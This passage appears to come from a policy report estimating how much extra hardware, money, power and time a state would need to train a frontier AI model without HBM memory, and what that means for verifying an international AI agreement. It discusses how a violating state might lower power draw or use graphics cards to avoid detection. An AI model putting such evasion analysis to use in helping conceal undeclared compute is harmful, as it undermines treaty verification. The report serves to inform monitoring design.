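The same method gives the other penalties. Money is the cost of a machine that the state builds and uses once. The RTX 5090 column uses the RTX PRO 6000's proportional errors.

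| Penalty | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 | Purpose-built chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, for a 100-day run | 2.6 (1.7–5.4) | 6.3 (4.2–13) | 1.45 (1.0–2.6) |
| Energy | 2.3 (1.3–4.2) | 4.9 (2.8–9) | 1.5 (1.1–2.3) |
| Money | 1.5 (1.0–3.3) | 2.5 (1.6–5.3) | 1.2 (0.8–2.3) |
| Time, with 146,000 chips | 2.6 (1.7–5.4) | 6.3 (4.2–13) | 1.45 (1.0–2.6) |

The time penalty equals the chip penalty, so the run would take about 260 days on 146,000 RTX PRO 6000s, with a range of 170 to 540 days. Much of that range exceeds the longest sensible run, so a state that got poor utilisation would have to buy more cards instead of waiting. The time penalty for the purpose-built chip excludes the years of design work.

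The inputs aren't fully independent. These ranges suit a race against an experienced rival. But if the state's own engineers would also get low utilisation from H200s, the two utilisation errors largely cancel and the RTX PRO 6000's chip penalty stays close to 2.6.

### Which inputs matter most

The ranking below shows how much each RTX PRO 6000 penalty changes when one input moves from its low value to its high value. A dash means little or no effect.

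| Input | Chips | Energy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation without HBM | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Run length | 2.6 | – | 2.6 |
| Utilisation of the baseline | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Rated power per unit of throughput | – | 2.0 | – |
| Price per chip | – | – | 1.5 |
| Servers, network and building | – | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Better evidence on utilisation would narrow the estimate more than anything else. One published run on ten thousand graphics cards would narrow it more than exact prices for every part in the machine. Utilisation is also the largest source of uncertainty for the purpose-built chip, where it changes the chip count by a factor of 2.0, followed by the quality of the design at 1.6. Price matters even less in that case, because the chips are such a small part of the cost.

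The choice of graphics card has an effect of similar size. Using RTX 5090s instead of RTX PRO 6000s multiplies the chip count by 2.4 and the energy by 2.1.

### What the energy penalty consists of

Before servers and cooling are counted, the RTX PRO 6000's energy penalty is 2.2, the product of two factors. The first is 1.7, because the card is rated at 600 watts for 503.8 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.19 watts per trillion, compared with 0.71 for the H200. The second is 1.3, because utilisation drops from 40% to 30%.

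Most of the factor of 1.7 seems to come from a power setting. Nvidia sells a second version of the card, the Max-Q, with the same processor, memory and manufacturing process. Its rated peak is 438.9 trillion operations per second at 300 watts. That is 0.68 watts per trillion operations per second, slightly better than the H200. The larger card uses twice the power for a rated peak 15% higher.

That comparison is too favorable to the Max-Q, because both peaks assume the highest clock speed, and a card limited to 300 watts probably can't hold it during heavy matrix arithmetic. If the Max-Q sustains a fraction of its peak seven-eighths as large as the 600-watt card does, the factor of 1.7 falls to 1.1, the low value in the table of inputs. The run would then need about 500,000 cards instead of 383,000, but they would draw 150 megawatts instead of 230. A state short of electricity or worried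 about detection might well accept the cost of the extra servers to reduce its power draw.

The H200's 700-watt power limit is also adjustable. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that an H200 capped at 400 watts was more efficient than an H100 at full power on a memory-limited test. A strict comparison would tune the power limits on both sides, and the resulting penalty would probably fall between the penalties for the two versions of the card.

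The penalty also depends on the rival's chip. The next table keeps the card at 30% utilisation and the baseline at 40%. The power ratings come from two Tom's Hardware articles, *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* for the two Blackwell chips and *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* for Rubin. In the last row, both sides train in 8 bits.

| Baseline | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Rated power | Power factor | Energy penalty | Chip penalty |
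|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 | 700 W | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 1,400 W | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 2,300 W | 2.1 | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 2,300 W | 4.5 | 6.0 | 23 |

In BF16, the energy penalty is a quarter to a half higher against the newer chips than against the H200, and it is lower against Rubin than against the B200. Most of Nvidia's recent gains have come from shorter number formats, so the penalty nearly triples against a rival who trains in 8 bits on Rubin.

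Rated power may also make Rubin look less efficient than it is. Nvidia says 40,000 Rubin chips fit into a 100-megawatt site. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, so the chips must run well below their reported 2.3-kilowatt rating. If they still reach the advertised speed, the RTX PRO 6000's whole-site energy penalty in BF16 is 4.6.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

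Mixing sparse and dense figures usually leaves an unexplained factor of two. Nvidia's H200 page lists a footnoted BF16 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, which is the sparse figure and twice the dense one. Dividing that by the RTX PRO 6000's dense 503.8 trillion gives a chip ratio of 3.9 instead of 2.0. Nvidia's page on eight-chip servers lists 32,000 trillion for Rubin and 36,000 trillion for the older B200, because the Rubin figure is dense and the B200 figure is sparse. A new flagship chip that appears slower than its predecessor is a sign that the figures have different bases. A related error is to combine the speed of one version of a chip with the power rating of another. According to a compilation by Andy Sun, the B200 is rated at 1,000 watts in one type of server and up to 1,200 watts in another.

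A difference in manufacturing process can look like an effect of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists the H200 on TSMC's 4N process and Rubin on the newer N3P, so part of Rubin's lead over a 4N graphics card would exist whatever memory the chips used. One way to test for this is to compare the non-HBM chip with an HBM chip made on the same process and see whether the penalty shrinks. The 7-nanometre MLU370-X8 has a chip ratio of 10.3 against the H200 but only 3.3 against the A100, a 7-nanometre chip with HBM. Karfakis and colleagues avoid the problem in their energy comparison by attaching each type of memory to the same processor at the same bandwidth.

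A utilisation figure measured on a small cluster is suspect when each chip had far more work per batch than it would have in the full run. Luo and colleagues measured 73% utilisation with 64 sequences per card, but in the reference run 151 RTX 5090s would have to share each sequence. Using 73% anyway would cut the estimate from 921,000 cards to 378,000.

Some developers count recomputed arithmetic as useful work. Full recomputation raises the arithmetic from six to eight FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run at 30% utilisation appears to reach 40%. Recalculating utilisation from tokens per second, at six FLOP per parameter for each token, corrects this. *Beam Model Technical Report* explicitly excludes recomputation, which is one reason its 21% can look poor beside other published figures.

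Hardware counters offer another check. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation from the share of time that a chip's matrix units are active, corrected for clock speed. This estimate includes recomputation and the zeros that software adds to fill out a matrix, so it should be slightly above the true utilisation. One job on 288 chips had a reported utilisation of 54%, which would have been among the best in the fleet, but the counters showed only 26%. The training software had used the wrong formula for that model's design and overstated the amount of arithmetic.

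We can tell whether an hourly price is a market rent or an owner's cost by multiplying it by the 43,800 hours in five years and comparing the total with the cost of the chip. The H200's $4.00 comes to about $175,000, nearly six times the chip's price, so it must be a market rent. The RTX 5090's $0.31 comes to about $13,600, close to what the card costs to own. The earlier cost penalty of 0.5 was misleading because it compared these two prices.

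Inference results are the easiest to misuse in a training estimate, because much of the research on chips without HBM concerns inference. *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) simulated a version of the A100 with 512 GB of ordinary DRAM in place of 80 GB of HBM. The simulated chip had half the memory bandwidth of the standard A100 but produced 1.42 times as much text. The paper estimated that the processor and memory would cost $296 instead of $711, making performance per dollar 3.41 times as high.

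The extra memory helped because it allowed batches more than twelve times as large, so each read of the parameters served many more users. Pre-training already processes thousands of tokens per read, so it would gain almost nothing from larger batches. The design also doubled the chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic, which would help training, but a designer could do the same on a chip with HBM. Zhang and colleagues left training for future work, and their cost figures exclude packaging, masks and design.

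Their other proposal shows how badly inference results can transfer to training. It keeps the HBM but removes half of the arithmetic units, which reduces inference speed by less than 5% on average. The same change would reduce training speed by nearly half, because training depends mainly on arithmetic.

Even for inference, the 3.41-fold gain in performance per dollar depends on very cheap memory. Zhang and colleagues price 512 GB at $154, or about 30 cents a gigabyte. If ordinary DRAM cost $3 a gigabyte and HBM cost $15, the 2025 prices used earlier for GDDR7 and HBM, the gain would be only 1.1-fold.

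Research on inference is usually easy to recognise by its units, such as tokens per second for each user, delay before the first word, or "goodput", the rate of answers delivered on time. *HBM Is Not All You Need* reports 4.8 times as much goodput per dollar from a mixture of chips with different memories, but part of that system still uses HBM to generate the text.

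## Judging whether a determined state would pay

A state that can't get HBM has to find more money, chips, ordinary memory and electricity, or accept a delay. China is a natural test case because it faces HBM export controls and has its own chip factories. The table gives central estimates of what both runs require on H200s and on RTX PRO 6000s.

| | Reference run, H200 | Reference run, RTX PRO 6000 | Limited breach, H200 | Limited breach, RTX PRO 6000 |
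|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 146,000 | 383,000 | 2,900 | 7,700 |
| Machine and electricity | $7.7 billion | $11.9 billion | $150 million | $200 million |
| Power | 184 MW | 420 MW | 3.6 MW | 8 MW |

### Money

The reference run's extra cost of $4.2 billion is about what OpenAI spends on computing in a month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. With RTX 5090s, the extra cost is $11.8 billion, or nearly three months of that spending. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another, which is more than the whole RTX PRO 6000 machine would cost.

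Governments have spent far more on projects they considered vital. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and the Apollo programme cost more than $250 billion in today's money. In China, a single memory company could cover the difference. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) made a profit of about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures in Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*

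The comparison with Apollo is a little unfair, because a whole AI programme may need ten times the computing of its final run. One machine could do all of it in just under three years, and the main added cost would be electricity. A state that wanted it done in 100 days would need ten machines, which would cost $119 billion instead of $77 billion. The extra $42 billion is less than OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, but few governments could spend that much without facing questions about its purpose.

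This comparison also depends on the price of an H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports a price of about $27,000 for Chinese buyers and as little as $17,000 to $19,000 for some customers. At $18,000, the H200 machine would cost about $5.9 billion, and the RTX PRO 6000's cost penalty would rise from 1.5 to 2.0.

Small states can't afford the reference run. A country with an annual GDP of $30 billion can't spend $12 billion on one machine, and would struggle to spend even $7.7 billion. It could, however, afford a limited breach with either kind of chip.

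### Chips

A state may already have enough chips with HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to trace most of the world's AI chips to specific companies, and attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Even if those chips were half as fast as an H200, about a quarter of them could complete the reference run in 100 days.

Chinese firms also hold HBM that may not have gone into chips yet. Besides the 7 million stacks reportedly bought just before the US controls, AI Frontiers counts 6 million from earlier purchases. It calculates that the total is enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. IFP estimates that a US rule from January 2026 could also allow China to buy up to a million H200s. An HBM check therefore does little until an agreement has brought existing chips and stacks under monitoring and ended legal chip imports.

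If an agreement achieved that, the state could try to buy graphics cards, but supply is already tight. IFP cites reports that Nvidia cancelled its new gaming cards for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by 30% to 40% to free memory for AI chips. An order for several hundred thousand cards would be hard to fill, and Nvidia would know about it.

China could also make the chips itself. Its only foundry for 7-nanometre-class chips is SMIC, which ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Fifteen chip companies want SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity, which Liang and Li consider a more immediate constraint than chip design (2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

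It is hard to estimate how much of SMIC's output the reference run would take. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article that gives few sources, puts the foundry's target at 70,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026 and its 2025 yield at just over 50%. At 30% utilisation, the run would need about 618,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100. At a 50% yield, those chips would take about 19,600 wafers, or little more than a week of the target output.

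But TMTPost equates the same 70,000 wafers a month with only 2.6 million AI chips a year. That is about three chips per wafer, while a wafer should yield around thirty good dies even if they are very large. Most of the wafers may go to phone and server processors, or one of the figures may be wrong. If 2.6 million is right, the run would use about a quarter of one year's output of AI chips.

IFP puts China's output lower still, estimating that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China can make in 2026. That implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H200-equivalents. The reference run without HBM needs about 195,000, or more than nine months of production.

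Limited HBM supply probably explains part of the gap between a week and nine months. AI Frontiers expects an HBM shortage to limit how many AI chips Huawei can produce. A chip without HBM would avoid that shortage, so the wafer count may be the better guide to what a determined state could do. Packaging and competing products could explain some of the rest of the gap.

On the same 7-nanometre process, doing without HBM raises the number of dies needed by only a third, from 464,000 to 618,000. Using existing graphics-card designs would raise it more. The run would need about 1.9 million Moore Threads S4000 cards, 4.2 times the number of A100-class chips with HBM.

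The state would have to take wafers from existing customers, because a new production line needs three to five years, according to TMTPost. Huawei already has 43% of the most advanced capacity under a five-year contract. But TMTPost describes this allocation as largely political, so a government that prioritized the run could change it.

This suggests that inspectors may do better to count logic dies than HBM when a state makes its own chips. Inspectors at one foundry could notice hundreds of thousands of unexplained large dies, whatever memory the state later paired with them. They would also have to watch older production lines, since the DF1000 is made on a 14-nanometre process.

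### Memory

Ordinary DRAM is unlikely to hold China back. China's CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM producer. Its share of global DRAM revenue was 10% in the second quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). Chen gives 9% for the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that CXMT could have 15% of world capacity by 2028.

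CXMT is also close to the leaders in LPDDR. In September 2026 it announced a new line of LPDDR5X, whose process it says yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one. China Daily's *CXMT to join front-runners with new chip* (2026) describes the company's next product, LPDDR6, as a 16 GB package that runs at up to 12.8 gigabits a second per wire, compared with about 10.7 for LPDDR5X. An expert it quoted in early August thought small batches might appear by the end of the year. China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reports that LPDDR6 was already in a flagship phone by the start of September.

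CXMT's revenue gives a rough idea of how much memory it makes. The company took in $17.8 billion in the third quarter, which is about 1.3 billion gigabytes at the $13.50 a gigabyte estimated earlier for DRAM in 2026. If CXMT has 9% of the market, the world produces around 15 billion gigabytes a quarter. The world figure is probably too high, because HBM costs more per gigabyte and accounts for a large share of the other makers' revenue.

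The 383,000 RTX PRO 6000s contain 37 million gigabytes of memory, about 0.25% of the world's quarterly DRAM output. That would be a far larger share of GDDR output, and China would have to get most of it from the three companies that dominate GDDR production. A Chinese design would more likely use LPDDR.

A slower processor also needs less memory bandwidth. Five LPDDR5X packages deliver about 385 GB/s, which is enough to keep a chip of the A100's speed busy on large matrices. The 618,000 chips would need 3.1 million packages, or 49 million gigabytes. That is about as much as three million high-end phones contain, and less than 4% of what CXMT makes in a quarter. The servers, at 1 TB each, would need another 77 million gigabytes. Together they would take about a tenth of one quarter's output, or a fifth if the real price per gigabyte were twice the assumed price.

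In February 2026, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese firms would make about 7 million HBM stacks that year, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a source it hadn't named. AI Frontiers puts the HBM generation CXMT is developing three to four years behind the leaders.

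That lag may not last. Wang (2026) points out in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* that profits from the shortage give CXMT more money to expand into HBM. A lack of equipment could slow it down. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that the company has stockpiled only enough tools to last until 2026 or 2027. If CXMT succeeds anyway, an agreement to monitor only the three foreign suppliers will miss its output, and inspectors will need access to Chinese memory plants too.

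### Electricity

The reference run needs 236 megawatts more on RTX PRO 6000s than on the baseline H200s, or 712 more on RTX 5090s. China has well over 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States about 1,300, so even the larger increase is less than 0.1% of either country's capacity. OpenAI's data centres alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so one ship's power plant might cover the extra 236 megawatts.

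Homemade 7-nanometre chips would draw somewhat more power. At the A100's rated 400 watts each, and with the same allowances for servers, network and cooling, the 618,000 chips need about 470 megawatts, compared with about 355 for the version with HBM. SMIC's chips would probably need more than this. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of Huawei's latest phone processor found it well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

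Power could still be a local problem. A grid connection for 420 megawatts takes time to build, and a country with only 10 gigawatts of capacity would have to set aside 4% of it. A large state can solve this by choosing a site near existing power stations.

### Time

The reference run takes 260 days on 146,000 RTX PRO 6000s, compared with 100 days on H200s. During the extra 160 days, the compute used in the largest training runs would roughly double if it kept growing fivefold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the combined gain would be equivalent to using 3.3 times as much compute. The delay would therefore be a serious loss for a state in an open race.

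The energy and cost penalties can also be expressed as time. Scher and Thiergart report that computation per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, so an energy penalty of 2.3 sets the state back about 21 months in efficiency. A cost penalty of 1.5 is equivalent to about 16 months of falling prices.

A purpose-built chip reduces the amount of hardware needed but may take years to design and produce. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be 125 times as large after a three-year wait. Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to use up most of the world's available computing within a few years, after which fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. A state that already has a suitable chip, as China might with the DF1000, can skip most of the wait.

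Delay matters much less to a violator if an agreement slows everyone else down. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes annual growth rates for such a world from earlier work: 6% in hardware, 50% in algorithms and 3% in spending. The longest run worth starting is then about two years, compared with 8.6 months at today's pace for hardware and algorithms. Parshall also uses these rates to estimate that a finished run would lose about a fifth of its value over a 160-day delay, compared with nearly half at today's pace.

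HBM controls do the most competitive harm to a state when there is no agreement and its rivals are racing ahead. Under an agreement that works, the state can tolerate a slower training run, and the main benefit of the delay is that inspectors have longer to find the run.

### Whether the penalty deters

The argument for watching HBM is that it makes a breach slower, larger and less certain to succeed. The state has to wait 160 days or find 237,000 more chips, and its engineers have to make unusual hardware work at a scale nobody has demonstrated. AI Frontiers argues that the gap in memory technology is already a significant barrier for China's AI industry, despite stockpiles and loopholes.

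The opposing argument is that no state would give up a decisive military or economic advantage to avoid paying a few times more. Suppose a state values success at G, pays C for the machine, and expects to lose L through sanctions or worse if others catch it in time. If p is the probability of being caught, breaking the agreement is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × G > C + p × L

Purely as an illustration, suppose G and L are both $500 billion. The state should then go ahead with H200s if p is below 49.2%, or with RTX PRO 6000s if p is below 48.8%. An extra $4.2 billion in cost hardly changes the decision, but raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% reverses it.

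The extra cost matters only to a state that values success at little more than the price of the machine. A government that valued success at $10 billion might pay $7.7 billion for the machine but not $11.9 billion. Such a government probably wouldn't break a treaty with the great powers, though, because the likely punishment would far exceed the gain.

The formula leaves out states' fear of one another. Baker and colleagues note that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust rivals to do the same. An HBM check that forces a cheater to build a larger machine over a longer period reassures other states somewhat. This could reduce the temptation to cheat first, even if the check wouldn't stop a government already set on cheating.

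### Whether a larger machine is easier to notice

The extra size makes the reference run only modestly harder to hide, because the H200 version is already very large. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively conceals them, but they consider the upper end difficult. The reference run is beyond that range even with HBM. Doing without HBM adds suppliers, construction and staff, so more people could reveal the project.

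A limited breach is harder to spot from outside with either kind of chip. Parshall shows that electricity grid measurements can reveal quite small undeclared loads, but he is considering private evaders. A government controls its own utilities and could refuse to share the data. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, three of the verification methods that Baker and colleagues propose, can work regardless of the chips' memory.

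### How the verdict changes with the size of the run

At 5×10^26 FLOP, the HBM check excludes many states that could otherwise attempt the run. A country without advanced chip factories would have to buy hundreds of thousands of graphics cards, nearly all from one American company. China could probably make enough chips and would have no trouble with the memory, power or money, but it would have to displace other customers at SMIC and might lose a year or more. Whether that delay is enough depends on how quickly inspectors could find the run and what other states would do about it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how other states would respond.

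At 10^25 FLOP, the check adds very little. The state needs about 4,800 more chips, $50 million and 4.4 megawatts. If it made its own 7-nanometre chips, it would need 12,400 of them, which would take about 400 wafers, less than a day's output at SMIC's target rate. Many governments and a good number of companies could afford this.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. A limited breach using graphics cards still takes thousands of cards, but they cost about $10,000 each and many ordinary businesses buy them. An agreement that sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to track large purchases of graphics cards as well as HBM.

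As algorithms improve, the smaller run also becomes more dangerous, and cheaper hardware will let more states do it without HBM.
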